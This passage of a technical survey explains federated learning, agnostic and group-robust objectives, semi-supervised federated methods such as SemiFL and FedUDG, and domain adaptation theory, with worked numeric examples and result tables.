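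The algorithm is also slow, because it has to search through the possible sets of honest participants. With 50 participants, about 2.4 million sets leave out at most five, and a computer could try them all if each model is quick to fit. With 200 participants, more than 10^27 sets leave out exactly 20. Qiao conjectures that any algorithm whose overhead grows more slowly than k must take more than polynomial time when some participants are dishonest.

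## What federated learning assumes about its clients

In federated learning, data stays with the people or institutions that produced it, and they exchange only models with a server. These participants, called clients, may be millions of phones or a handful of hospitals. In each round of the usual algorithm, federated averaging, the server picks some clients at random and sends them the current model. Each client takes several gradient steps on its own data and returns the new parameters, and the server averages them. Returned parameters can still reveal training data, so many systems add secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that lets the server see only sums across clients.

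Averaging weights each client by how much data it contributes, so the model can fail clients with little data. The pooled data may also be a poor sample of the people who will use the model. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) explains that phones usually train only while idle, charging and on free wi-fi, which mostly means at night. Because night falls at different times in different places, the clients available at any moment come disproportionately from certain regions.

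### An unknown mixture of clients

Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, therefore stop assuming that the pooled data resembles future use. They assume only that future data will be some mixture of k groups, with unknown proportions q from a set Q that the developer chooses. A group can be a single client or many similar ones. The objective is

min over f in F of max over q in Q of [q_1 L_1(f) + … + q_k L_k(f)]

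If Q contains every mixture, this is the group DRO objective. A smaller Q makes the objective less pessimistic. For a model with losses of 0.05 and 0.40 on two groups, the worst case over all mixtures is 0.40. If the developer knows that neither group will exceed 70% of users, the worst case falls to 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.295.

There is no shared ground truth in this setting. The groups can differ arbitrarily, and the learner needs labelled data from each. Mohri and colleagues use conflicting labels to prove that averaging can fail to minimise the worst-group loss even with unlimited data. Their example has only one possible input. Group 1 always labels it 1, and group 2 labels it 0 or 1 with equal probability. Training on equal amounts of data from both groups gives a model that predicts 1 with probability 0.75, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.29 on group 1 and 0.84 on group 2. The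 agnostic solution predicts 1 with probability 0.5 and has a loss of 0.69 on both.

The agnostic solution has a lower worst-group loss than the averaged model, but one group's label noise makes it worse for the other group, as in Agarwal and Zhang's coin example. Its worst regret is 0.69, compared with 0.29 for the averaged model.

### The price of an unfamiliar mixture

A model can be tested against mixtures that look nothing like the training data, but the guarantee weakens as they move away from it. Let n_i be the number of examples from group i and n the total. Mohri and colleagues measure the distance by the skewness

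s(q) = n (q_1²/n_1 + … + q_k²/n_k)

which is 1 when q matches the sample proportions and larger otherwise. Suppose losses lie between 0 and M. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F and every q in Q satisfy

L_q(f) ≤ L̂_q(f) + 2R_q + Mr + M √(s(q) log(N_r/δ) / 2n)

Here L_q(f) is the expected loss on the mixture q, and L̂_q(f) is the same mixture of training losses. R_q measures how well F can fit random noise. If F has VC dimension d, R_q is at most √(2 s(q) d log(en/d) / n). The last term accounts for chance variation in the sample. To make the bound hold for every q in Q at once, the proof uses a finite set of N_r mixtures, chosen so that every q is within r of one of them. This adds the term Mr and puts N_r inside the logarithm.

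The bound depends on skewness and sample size only through the ratio s(q)/n, apart from logarithms, so the guarantee is about as strong as one from n/s(q) ordinary examples. If all the weight falls on group i, then s(q) = n/n_i and the guarantee is only as strong as one from n_i examples, however much data the other groups have. If every phone were a group, n_i would be the few hundred examples on one phone. Mohri and colleagues suggest forming larger groups instead, for example by the user's language or by the app in which people type.

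### The algorithm and the census experiment

The bound is a reason to subtract a penalty of μ(s(q) − 1) from the objective, which keeps the weights from drifting too far towards groups with few examples. Another penalty limits the complexity of the model. In each of T steps, the algorithm takes a gradient step on the model's parameters, adds a multiple of each group's estimated loss to that group's weight, and moves the weights to the nearest point in Q. For example, if two groups have weights of 0.5 and losses of 0.05 and 0.40, with no penalty and a step size of 1, the weights become 0.55 and 0.90, and the nearest mixture is 0.325 and 0.675. The output is the average of the parameters over all T steps. For convex losses, its expected gap from the optimum shrinks as 1/√T.

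In their main experiment, Mohri and colleagues used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They split the 32,561 training examples into two groups, 413 people with doctorates and 32,148 without, and trained a logistic regression model in four ways. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over 50 runs.

| Training | Doctorate | No doctorate |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate group only | 73.6 | 53.1 |
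| Other group only | 69.5 | 82.3 |
| All data pooled | 69.6 | 82.2 |
| Agnostic | 71.5 | 80.2 |

Compared with pooling, the agnostic model gained 1.9 points for people with doctorates and lost 2.0 for everyone else, who make up 99% of the data. The skewness is 79 when all the weight is on people with doctorates and 20 when the two groups are weighted equally. Equal weighting therefore reduces the effective sample size from 32,561 to about 1,600.

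The best model for people with doctorates was trained on just 413 examples. One logistic regression evidently doesn't suit both groups, but the accuracies alone don't show whether the groups follow different rules or the model is too simple to express a shared one.

### Five ways in which clients differ

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* lists five kinds of difference between clients. Whether one model can serve everybody depends on the kind.

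| What differs | Example | Can one model serve all clients? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Thicker or more slanted handwriting | Yes, if F can express the shared rule |
| Label frequencies | Kangaroos are common only in Australia | Yes, if the classes are easy to tell apart |
| How a class looks | Parked cars covered in snow | Yes, unless one client's version of a class looks like another class elsewhere |
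| Label for the same input | People complete the same sentence differently | No, unless it knows who the client is |
| Amount of data | Some phones hold far more text than others | Yes, but small clients may have little influence |

*Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* (2026) regards differences in clients' inputs as useful diversity. It considers unequal amounts of data a minor problem for choosing clients, as long as the server knows how much data each client has.

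Label frequencies change the conditional probability of a label given an ambiguous input, and therefore the right answer. If a kangaroo is twice as likely as a deer to produce a particular blurred photograph, the probability that the photograph shows a kangaroo is 67% where the two animals are equally common, but 2% where kangaroos make up only 1% of the two. A shared model can still work if each client adjusts its predictions to the local label frequencies, but the client has to know or estimate them.

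When clients label the same input differently, they need different models. Clustered methods train several models and share each one among similar clients. For instance, the server can send every model to every client, and each client trains the one with the lowest loss on its own labelled data. The number of examples needed then grows mainly with the number of distinct labelling rules, as Deng and Qiao showed for collaborative learning.

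Personalised methods give each client its own model. Mohri and colleagues suggest mixing the shared model f with a local model f_i, as α_i f + (1 − α_i) f_i, where α_i would be near 1 for a client with little data. Personal models can make an apparently hard problem trivial. If every client has examples of only one class, a good shared model may be difficult to train, but each client's own model can be right every time by always predicting that class. A shared model is still necessary for new clients with no data, and developers can check one model more easily than a million before release.

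Both responses depend on labels from the client. Without them, a client can't determine which cluster's model has the lowest loss or what α_i should be. The server could group clients by their inputs, but it would put two hospitals with identical patients and different diagnostic criteria in the same cluster.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* notes that researchers have usually created artificial clients by dividing one dataset according to its labels. These clients differ in label frequencies, but their labels all come from the same source, so most experiments don't test what happens when clients label the same example differently.

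### Which parts of on-demand sampling survive

A few hospitals could support on-demand sampling, but phones can't, because the server has to use whichever ones are available and each is likely to take part at most once. Finding out which group a phone belongs to may also invade its owner's privacy. Each round of communication is slow, so an algorithm that needs hundreds of thousands of rounds is impractical.

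Ro, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging*, adapt the agnostic objective to these limits. Each round has four steps:

1. The server picks clients at random and sends them the model, with a scaling factor for each group. The factor is the group's weight divided by the average number of examples it supplied in recent rounds.
2. Each client measures the model's loss on its examples from every group and then trains on its data for many steps.
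3. Secure aggregation gives the server the total loss and number of examples for each group, and the sum of the clients' models, scaled by the factors.
4. The server averages the models and raises the weights of groups with high losses, using the same exponential rule as group DRO.

The server can therefore still measure group losses and change the group weights, since both need only sums, but it can't choose which clients to sample. Raising the weight of Argentine users makes the Argentine phones that take part count for more, but it doesn't bring in new ones. The server thus loses the saving that Haghtalab and colleagues get from choosing samples adaptively, and the skewness bound applies again. Reweighting also can't correct for differences between the phones that take part and other phones in the same group.

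Missing clients can also distort the group weights. If no examples from a group arrive in a round, the algorithm records that group's loss as zero, so its weight falls relative to the others. With 500 clients per round, a group that makes up 0.1% of clients would be absent from about 61% of rounds, and could lose weight even if the model performs badly on it.

Ro and colleagues tested the method on real phones by training a model to predict the next word on a Spanish keyboard. About 1.5 million clients took part over 3,000 rounds. The table gives perplexity, which rises with cross-entropy loss, so lower is better.

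| Training | Argentina | Other Latin American countries | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 56.0 | 50.5 | 44.2 |
| Argentine clients only | 55.0 | 62.2 | 52.8 |
| Agnostic | 53.4 | 60.6 | 52.2 |

Argentina began as the worst group and improved, but the other Latin American countries ended at 60.6, worse than Argentina had been at the start. The method therefore did worse than plain averaging on its own objective. The agnostic model performed much like the one trained only on Argentine clients, which suggests that Argentina gained too much weight and kept it. A simulation with Stack Overflow questions and answers came closer to the intended result. Perplexity fell from 53.1 to 51.9 on answers, the harder group, but rose from 43.4 to 52.7 on questions, so worst-group perplexity improved by only 0.4.

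### When only the server has labels

All these methods need labels from every group, but few people label the data on their phones. Semi-supervised federated learning also uses unlabelled data. The labels may be available at the server, on a few clients, or for a small part of every client's data.

*SemiFL* (Diao, Ding and Tarokh, 2021) studies a setting where only the server has labelled data, as when a central hospital has experts but its rural branches do not. A client can create pseudo-labels with FixMatch, a standard method. The model classifies a slightly altered copy of each image, and if its confidence exceeds a threshold, the client trains on a heavily altered copy, using the predicted class as the label.

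Simply combining this with federated averaging greatly reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a model trained only on the server's 4,000 labelled images was 76.9% accurate. Adding the unlabelled clients reduced accuracy to about 40%. Wrong pseudo-labels made the model worse, so it produced more of them.

SemiFL breaks this cycle in two ways. The server retrains the averaged model on its own labelled data in every round, and clients assign their pseudo-labels as soon as they receive the model, before local training can degrade it. When all clients had the same mix of classes, accuracy reached 93.1% with both changes, compared with 81.7% with only the server's retraining and 47.0% with only early pseudo-labelling.

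The benefit shrinks as the clients' class frequencies diverge. The table shows accuracy in per cent for 100 clients. Training with every label gives 95.3%.

| | 250 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Server's labelled data only | 42.4 | 76.9 |
| SemiFL, same class mix on every client | 88.2 | 93.1 |
| SemiFL, moderately different mixes | 71.9 | 88.9 |
| SemiFL, very different mixes | 63.0 | 84.5 |
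| SemiFL, at most two classes per client | 60.0 | 85.3 |

Even in the most extreme case, unlabelled clients help considerably. But every client holds a slice of CIFAR-10, so the experiment assumes that clients share a labelling rule and have similar images within each class. A real rural branch might have different patients, older equipment and its own diagnostic habits. *CATCHFed* (2025) uses the same kind of pseudo-labels from the server's model, so it also depends on the server's rule being right for the clients.

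### A few labels on every client

A client with some labels of its own can compare its local model with the shared one. In *Mind the Gap*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025) found that as clients' class frequencies diverge, the local model becomes more confident, the shared model becomes less confident, and pseudo-labels become less accurate. Removing the wrong pseudo-labels by hand raised accuracy almost to the level of training on pooled data, so these errors accounted for most of the lost accuracy.

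Their method, SAGE, blends the local model's label with the shared model's label if the local model's confidence is above a threshold. If the two confidences differ by c, the local label gets weight exp(−κc), where κ is a constant, and the shared label gets the rest. With κ = 2 and confidences of 0.99 and 0.60, the local label gets a weight of 46%. If only the shared model is confident enough, SAGE uses the shared label, and if neither model is, it skips the example.

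SAGE treats a large difference in confidence as a sign that the local model has overfitted to its client's unusual mix of classes. That is reasonable in the experiments, where each dataset is again a single collection divided among clients. But if a client follows a different rule, its local model may be confident because it is right, and SAGE would then move the pseudo-label towards the wrong answer.

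*FedSwitch* keeps a separate teacher model on each client, so it needs the same clients to return in later rounds, as *A Practical Recipe for Semi-Supervised Federated ASR* (2026) points out. This requirement suits hospitals better than phones. *Closing the Alignment-Maturity Gap in Federated Prototype Learning* (2026) states that each client's unlabelled examples must belong to classes already known to that client.

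### Labels on some clients, tests on new ones

*FedUDG* (Ren, Gan and Yu, 2026) sets the hardest test so far. Fewer than half of the clients have labels, and the model must work on a new client whose images look different from those of every training client. In one experiment, the test images were in one of four styles (photographs, art paintings, cartoons or sketches). Three labelled clients had images in the other three styles, and six unlabelled clients had images from another collection.

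FedUDG trains two classifiers on top of the same network. Labelled and unlabelled clients both update the main classifier, but only labelled clients update the second, so pseudo-labels never change it directly. An unlabelled client accepts a pseudo-label only if the main classifier gives the same answer for two slightly altered copies of the image and the second classifier agrees. All three predictions must also have a confidence of at least 0.8 and similar probabilities for the other classes. The client uses rejected images only to make the network's internal features less sensitive to changes in appearance. The server limits the unlabelled clients' combined share of each average to half, however many there are.

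Federated averaging on the three labelled clients alone had an average accuracy of 82.2% over the four test styles. Four earlier semi-supervised methods scored lower, between 78.4% and 81.1%, despite having more data. They were designed for clients that take part in training, not for new ones. FedUDG scored 83.1% without the unlabelled clients and 86.6% with them. About 91% of the pseudo-labels it accepted late in training were correct.

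The benefit depends heavily on which client has labels. FedUDG classified 96.0% of photographs correctly when it had labels only for art paintings, but 36.0% of sketches when it had labels only for photographs, below the 41.7% of an earlier method. To provide formal privacy protection, Ren and colleagues added noise during training, which limits how much the model can reveal about any one example. Accuracy fell from 86.6% to between 56.7% and 24.5%, depending on the amount of noise.

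FedUDG tolerates large differences in how a class looks, but requires each class to mean the same thing at every client. Ren and colleagues ensured this partly by hand, matching "face" in one collection to "person" in the other. The agreement test can't check this assumption, because both classifiers learn the class definitions from the labelled clients. If an unlabelled hospital defines an abnormality differently, the classifiers can agree confidently on labels that its doctors would reject.

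## How related groups must be for labels to carry over

A hospital that has scans but no diagnoses may be able to use a model trained on another hospital's patients. Domain adaptation theory studies when this works. A learner receives labelled examples from one distribution (group 1) and only inputs from another (group 2), and has to return a model with a low loss on group 2.

### Two worlds with the same data

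Suppose the inputs are numbered 1 to 1,000. Group 1 contains only the odd-numbered inputs and group 2 only the even-numbered ones, with every input equally common within its group. Every label in group 1 is 0, while the labels in group 2 are either all 0 or all 1. A learner that sees labels only from group 1 gets the same data either way, so it returns the same model, which is wrong on at least half of group 2 in one of the two cases.

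*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) uses interleaved groups like these to show how little some natural assumptions help. The groups have similar marginals, meaning that any stretch of the number line contains almost equal shares of each. They also share a labelling rule, because no input has one label in group 1 and a different label in group 2. But no input occurs in both groups, so the shared rule doesn't restrict group 2's labels. The result holds for every learning algorithm and any amount of data, whenever F has a finite VC dimension and there are infinitely many possible inputs.

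Real groups can also have almost no inputs in common. Two hospitals, for example, will hardly ever produce identical scans. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues note that when the possible inputs far outnumber the samples, almost any labels are consistent with a shared rule. Assuming a shared rule is therefore useful only when something limits how its labels can change from one input to the next.

Collecting more scans doesn't help either. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that a useful assumption must rule out some of the compatible labellings in advance.

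### Four degrees of relatedness

Awasthi, Kale and Pensia discuss several such assumptions for group DRO. Let f_1 and f_2 be the best models in F for groups 1 and 2. From strongest to weakest, the conditions are:

- Similar distributions: P_1 and P_2 give every event nearly the same probability. The largest difference is their total variation distance.
- Similar losses: L_1(f) and L_2(f) are close for every model f in F.
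- Transfer of near-optimal models: every model with a small regret on group 1 also has a small regret on group 2.
- Transfer of the best model: L_2(f_1) − L*_2 ≤ Δ, where Δ is the transfer gap. Only f_1 has to do well on group 2.

Each condition implies the next. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the total variation distance is t, no model's losses on the two groups can differ by more than t. Now suppose that losses differ by at most t, and that f has a regret of ε on group 1. Then

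L_2(f) ≤ L_1(f) + t = L*_1 + ε + t ≤ L_1(f_2) + ε + t ≤ L*_2 + ε + 2t

so f has a regret of at most ε + 2t on group 2. And since f_1 has no regret on group 1, it transfers whenever all near-optimal models do.

Cutoff rules on a number line show that the implications don't hold in reverse. Suppose a single cutoff labels both of the interleaved groups. The groups share no inputs, so their total variation distance is 1, the largest possible. But every cutoff rule has nearly the same loss on both, differing by at most one input in 500, or 0.002.

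Models that are near-optimal on one group can also do well on another, even if other models have very different losses on the two groups. Suppose the true cutoff is 0.7, with group 1's inputs spread evenly over [0, 1] and group 2's over [0.6, 0.8]. A model with its cutoff at 0.6 has a loss of 0.1 on group 1 and 0.5 on group 2. But any model with a loss of at most 0.01 on group 1 has its cutoff within 0.01 of 0.7, so its loss on group 2 is at most 0.05.

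Finally, the best model can transfer even when near-optimal ones don't. Suppose the true cutoff is still 0.7, but 99.9% of group 1's inputs lie in [0, 0.5] and the remaining 0.1% are spread over (0.5, 1], where all of group 2's inputs lie. The best model for group 1 has its cutoff at 0.7 and makes no errors on group 2. A model with its cutoff at 1 has a regret of only 0.0006 on group 1, but it is wrong on 60% of group 2. A learner with a few hundred labels may well choose it. Awasthi and colleagues therefore rely on the weakest condition only when group 1 has unlimited labels, and otherwise assume that all near-optimal models transfer. They add that it would not be enough for some near-optimal model to do well on group 2, because the learner would need labels from group 2 to identify it.

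They consider the two strongest conditions unrealistic. For example, with linear models and squared loss, every model has similar losses on two groups only if the groups have similar covariances between input features and similar best models. Two hospitals could fail to meet this condition if one had much older patients, even if their doctors used the same criteria.

The weakest condition is easier to meet, but a transfer gap of Δ can make a loss of Δ unavoidable. Awasthi and colleagues prove this with another pair of worlds. Suppose F contains straight lines through the origin and the loss is squared error. Group 1 always has input 1 and label 1, so its best slope is 1. Group 2 always has input 2, and its label is 2.2 in one world and 1.8 in the other. A slope of 1 predicts 2 for group 2, which gives a loss of 0.04 in both worlds. The right slope for group 2 would have zero loss, so Δ is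 0.04. A steeper line has a loss above 0.04 if the label is 1.8, and a shallower line does if the label is 2.2.

### Discrepancy and the missing labels

Comparing losses directly requires labels from both groups. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) splits the comparison into a part that depends only on inputs and a part that depends on labels.

For the inputs, take any two models in F and compare how often they disagree in group 1 with how often they disagree in group 2. The discrepancy D is the largest difference over all pairs of models. (The paper works with 2D, which it calls the HΔH-divergence.) For the labels, let λ be the smallest value of L_1(h) + L_2(h) that any single model h in F achieves. In classification, every model f in F satisfies

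L_2(f) ≤ L_1(f) + D + λ

To see why, let h be the model that achieves λ. Whenever f is wrong in group 2, either h is wrong too or the two models disagree, so L_2(f) is at most L_2(h) plus their rate of disagreement in group 2. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in group 1 by at most D. The rate in group 1 is at most L_1(f) + L_1(h), because at least one model is wrong whenever they disagree. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. With a loss of 0.05 on group 1, D = 0.04 and λ = 0.03, the loss on group 2 is at most 0.12.

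The same argument works with the groups exchanged, so every model's losses on the two groups differ by at most D + λ. A small discrepancy and a small λ therefore guarantee similar losses. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved that both are necessary for a general guarantee. In the interleaved example, D is at most 0.002, but λ is 0.998 in the world where group 2's labels are all 1, because no cutoff rule can do well on both groups. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues conclude that a shared labelling rule can't replace a small D or a small λ, and is unnecessary when both are small. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives the same account of which conditions are necessary and sufficient.

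### Why a shared labelling rule is not enough

Shared ground truth can't be ranked by strength alongside the four conditions, because it neither implies nor follows from any of them. Two hospitals with almost identical distributions may still label a rare kind of scan differently, while hospitals that use the same labelling rule may have such different patients that one's labels are useless to the other.

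Suppose that labels are 1 above a cutoff of 0.7 and 0 below it, and that F contains all cutoff rules. Group 1's inputs lie in [0, 0.5] and group 2's are spread evenly over [0.5, 1]. Group 1's labels are all 0, so they don't determine where in [0.5, 1] the cutoff lies, as in the similar example from collaborative learning. A compromise cutoff of 0.75 has an error of only 10% on group 2 when the true cutoff is 0.7, but group 1's labels would also fit a true cutoff of 0.5 or 1, and the error would then be 50%. The true rule belongs to F and makes no mistakes on either group, so λ is zero. The discrepancy is 1, because the models with cutoffs at 0.5 and 1 never disagree on group 1 and always disagree on group 2.

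Coverage repairs this. Suppose that one noiseless rule f* labels both groups, and that no input is more than C times as common in group 2 as in group 1. With p_1 and p_2 as the densities of the two marginals, the condition is p_2(x) ≤ C·p_1(x) for every x. A model's loss is the probability of the inputs where it disagrees with f*, so

L_2(f) = ∫ 1[f(x) ≠ f*(x)] p_2(x) dx ≤ C ∫ 1[f(x) ≠ f*(x)] p_1(x) dx = C·L_1(f)

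An error of ε on group 1 therefore means an error of at most Cε on group 2. In the earlier example with inputs in [0, 1] and [0.6, 0.8], C is 5, so a loss of 0.01 on group 1 became at most 0.05 on group 2. To guarantee an error of ε on group 2, the learner has to reach ε/C on group 1, which takes about Cd/ε labels if F contains f*. With d = 10, ε = 0.01 and C = 5, the learner needs about 5,000 labels instead of 1,000.

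C can be very large when inputs have many features. With 20 independent features, each with a density ratio of up to 1.5, the ratios multiply and C is about 3,300. But the proof only requires that, for every f the learner might return, the inputs on which f and f* disagree are at most C times as common in group 2 as in group 1.

The argument still holds with noisy labels if the label has the same conditional distribution in both groups, but the inequality is then useful for excess risk rather than loss. No model can beat the best possible predictor on any input, so each input contributes a non-negative amount to a model's excess risk, and moving to group 2 multiplies each contribution by at most C. Regret doesn't have this property when the best predictor lies outside F. A model may do worse than f_1 on some inputs and better on others, and differences that cancel in group 1 may not cancel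 under group 2's input distribution.

### The rule must also belong to F

Let the label be y = x² in both groups, and let F contain all straight lines. If group 1's inputs are spread evenly over [0, 1], the best line under squared error is x − 1/6, with an average loss of 0.006. If group 2's inputs are spread evenly over [2, 3], the same line has an average loss of about 17.3 there. At x = 2.5, for example, it predicts 2.33, but the true label is 6.25. The best line for group 2, roughly 5x − 6.17, also has a loss of 0.006 on that group, so the transfer gap is about 17.3 even though the groups share a noiseless rule.

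This example also lacks coverage, but coverage alone wouldn't be enough. In a mirrored version of an example from Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, the label is 1 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 0 everywhere else, and F contains only cutoff rules. Group 1 is spread evenly over [0, 1] and group 2 over [0.9, 1], so C is 10. The best cutoff for group 1 is 0.7, which is wrong only on the top 10% of inputs, but those include all of group 2's inputs. The coverage inequality still holds, but it only limits the error on group 2 to 10 × 0.1 = 1, which no error rate can exceed.

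One remedy is to reweight group 1's labelled examples so that their inputs match group 2's. Here, the reweighted examples all lie above 0.9 and have the label 0, so the learner chooses a cutoff at 1 and makes no mistakes on group 2. If group 2's labels were all 1, the learner would see the same data, but the reweighted model would be wrong on every group 2 example and the original model would be right on all of them. λ is lower in the case where reweighting fails (0.1 against 0.2). *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) shows that, in general, a reweighting that reduces the discrepancy can raise λ by any amount, and the learner can't observe the increase.

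When the rule does belong to F, a learner can sometimes do without coverage. If the truth were a straight line, inputs in [0, 1] would be enough to predict the label at 2.5. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, presents a theorem for models with a fixed set of parameters, one setting of which gives the true conditional distribution in both groups. Under certain conditions, fitting the model by maximum likelihood to n labelled examples from group 1 gives an excess risk on group 2 of order

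Tr(I_2 I_1⁻¹) / n

where I_1 and I_2 are the groups' Fisher information matrices, which measure how precisely each group's data determines the parameters. For a line through the origin with constant noise, the trace is the average of x² in group 2 divided by its average in group 1. For inputs in [2, 3] and [0, 1] this is 19, so the excess risk is about 19 times as high on group 2 as on group 1. That is expensive but far from hopeless, even though the groups have no inputs in common. Everything depends on the line being correct, though, and a curve that began to bend only above x = 1 would produce the same labelled data.

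### Leaving the label-poor group out

Under the two strongest conditions, a developer can train without group 2. Suppose each label-poor group has a label-rich partner, and every model's losses on the two differ by at most t. The learner minimises the worst-group loss over the label-rich groups alone. The resulting model's worst loss on those groups is at most OPT, because dropping groups from a maximum can't raise its minimum. Its loss on a label-poor group is at most t higher than on the partner, so its worst-group loss over all groups is at most OPT + t. If OPT is 0.15 and t is 0.02, that loss is at most 0.17. Using the unlabelled data couldn't lower it by more than 0.02, since no model in F has a worst-group loss below OPT.

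This stops working when only good models transfer, because a model that compromises between conflicting label-rich groups may not be good for any of them. In a one-feature version of an example from Awasthi and colleagues, F again contains lines through the origin and the loss is squared error. One label-rich group follows y = x, another follows y = −x, and the average of x² is 1 in both. A label-poor group also follows y = x, but its inputs are ten times as large. The transfer gap is zero because the best line for the first group also fits the label-poor group perfectly.

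| Slope of the line | Label-rich, y = x | Label-rich, y = −x | Label-poor, y = x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100.00 |
| 0.82 | 0.03 | 3.31 | 3.31 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

A learner that ignores the label-poor group chooses a slope of 0, which minimises the larger of the losses on the other two groups, and has a loss of 100 on the group it ignored. The best slope for all three is about 0.82, with a worst-group loss of 3.31. In the original example, which has many features, fitting a few labels from the label-poor group directly doesn't fix the problem, because when there are fewer labels than features, some model fits them all and still has a large loss on the group.

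### What unlabelled inputs can tell a learner

To find the slope of 0.82, a learner needs to know that the label-poor group follows y = x and that its inputs are ten times as large as the other group's. It can measure the inputs from unlabelled data, but it needs an assumption or a few labels to get the labelling rule. If the rule were the same but the inputs were only twice as large, the best slope would be 0.33.

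This leaves unlabelled data with a limited but important use, which is to show how often each input occurs in the group and therefore where a model's mistakes would do the most harm. As Wegel and colleagues point out, this information may be unrelated to the labels. It matters whenever F forces a compromise. In the example with y = x², a learner that knew the rule exactly would still need to know where group 2's inputs lie to choose between x − 1/6 and 5x − 6.17. *Domain adaptation* (2012) proves a related result for learners that must return a model from a predefined class. In some settings, such a learner needs data from the group it will serve, even under assumptions that would otherwise let labels from elsewhere replace that data.

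Unlabelled inputs can also reduce the number of labels needed from group 1. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that the total sample may have to grow with the number of possible inputs, even under strong assumptions and when a small class contains a perfect rule. But it also describes settings where most of this sample can be unlabelled inputs from group 2, and the number of labels needed from group 1 depends on the VC dimension in the usual way. A developer could then use the learned rule to pseudo-label group 2's inputs and train on them.

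### What can be checked without labels

A developer can't confirm from unlabelled data that two groups have similar distributions, because the relationship between inputs and labels may differ between the groups. Even comparing the input distributions is difficult. According to Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, no method can accurately estimate the total variation distance between arbitrary distributions from finite samples. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) report that in simple cases, testing whether two distributions are close can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of features.

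Discrepancy is easier to estimate, because it involves only the inputs on which models in F disagree. A simpler, related measure compares how often a single model answers 1 in each group. A developer can estimate this by training a classifier from F to tell the two groups' inputs apart. If the best one misclassifies 45% of each group, the difference is 1 − 0.45 − 0.45 = 0.10. Finding the best classifier exactly is intractable for most useful classes, and a worse classifier makes the groups look more alike than they are. The estimate also needs a lot of data. With d = 10 and 95% confidence, the bound of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues adds 0.57 for sampling error with 10,000 inputs per group, which makes the bound useless, and 0.07 with a million.

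No amount of unlabelled data is enough to estimate λ in general. In the interleaved example, λ is 0 in one world and 0.998 in the other, but the learner's data is the same in both. *Multi-Task Learning with Labeled and Unlabeled Tasks* (Pentina and Lampert, 2016) addresses this problem when only some tasks have labels. It bounds the average error by a sum that includes measured discrepancies and unknown λ terms, and its algorithm minimises only the part that can be computed. The paper justifies this with an assumption it calls task smoothness, that tasks with similar marginals probably have similar best models. This is plausible for reviews of two products that use the same words, since the words probably mean the same things in both, but not for hospitals that use different diagnostic criteria.

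If the developer assumes a shared rule in F, they can learn more from unlabelled inputs. Klivans and colleagues study learners that either reject group 2 or accept it and return a model. With high probability, any model the learner returns must have an error of at most ε on group 2, and the learner must accept if the two marginals are equal. For example, suppose the rule is a cutoff, and group 1's highest input with the label 0 is 0.68 and its lowest with the label 1 is 0.71. The true cutoff lies between them, so a model with its cutoff anywhere in that interval can only be wrong there. The learner accepts if the share of group 2's inputs that fall in the interval is safely below ε. Group 2 could be very different from group 1 and still pass. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) also covers learners that can abstain on individual inputs.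 In this example, such a learner would abstain only between 0.68 and 0.71.

With many features, the region of possible mistakes is harder to find. Klivans and colleagues' main alternative takes products of a few features and compares their averages in the two groups. It rejects if the averages differ, and otherwise fits a polynomial to group 1's labels. This works for several standard classes when group 1's inputs have a known, simple distribution. For other classes, checking is much harder than learning. One example is the class of monotone rules, which give a yes-or-no answer from yes-or-no features and never switch from yes to no when a feature changes from no to yes. Learning these rules takes time exponential in roughly the square root of the number of features, but any learner that must also accept or reject takes time exponential in the number of features. In collaborative learning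 without noise, checking is easier than learning, because a few labels are enough to check a model that took many to learn.

An algorithm can reject a group even if the model works well on it. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that the original algorithms could reject because of a tiny difference between the groups' input distributions. It develops versions that must accept any group whose inputs are within a chosen total variation distance of group 1's, but only when group 1's inputs follow one of a limited set of distributions.

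All these guarantees weaken when no model in F is perfect on both groups. Klivans and colleagues prove that an error proportional to λ is then unavoidable. Stavropoulos reduces the remaining terms with a quantity called the shift multiaccuracy error. For a model h, it is the largest value, over all f in F, of the rate at which h and f disagree in group 2 minus L_1(f). A learner can estimate it from group 1's labels and group 2's inputs. If f is the model that achieves λ, then L_2(h) is at most L_2(f) plus the rate at which h and f disagree in group 2, so

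L_2(h) ≤ (shift multiaccuracy error of h) + λ

Earlier guarantees for accepted models also included L*_1. If the two groups are identical and the best model is wrong on 10% of examples, λ is 0.2, and removing L*_1 lowers the guaranteed error from about 0.3 to 0.2. Stavropoulos's learner can make the first term of the new bound small and verify that it is small, but λ remains unknown.

A small random sample of labels from group 2 makes checking much easier. By a standard bound, about 740 labels are enough to estimate one fixed model's error to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, however complex F is. If group 1's best model has an error of 0.08 on the sample, its true error on group 2 is probably at most 0.13. The transfer gap is then also at most 0.13, because L*_2 can't be negative.

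## Labelling one group's data with another group's model

If a label-rich group's model works tolerably well on a label-poor group, a developer can use it to fill in the missing labels. Awasthi and colleagues build a group DRO algorithm on this idea. Their simplest version assumes that label-rich groups have unlimited labels and that label-poor groups have unlimited inputs but no labels. It also assumes that the developer knows each label-poor group's source, meaning the label-rich group whose best model does best on it. The algorithm has three steps:

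1. Fit the best model in F to each label-rich group.
2. Label each label-poor group's inputs with its source's model.
3. Find the model in F with the smallest worst regret over all groups, using real labels for the label-rich groups and pseudo-labels for the others.

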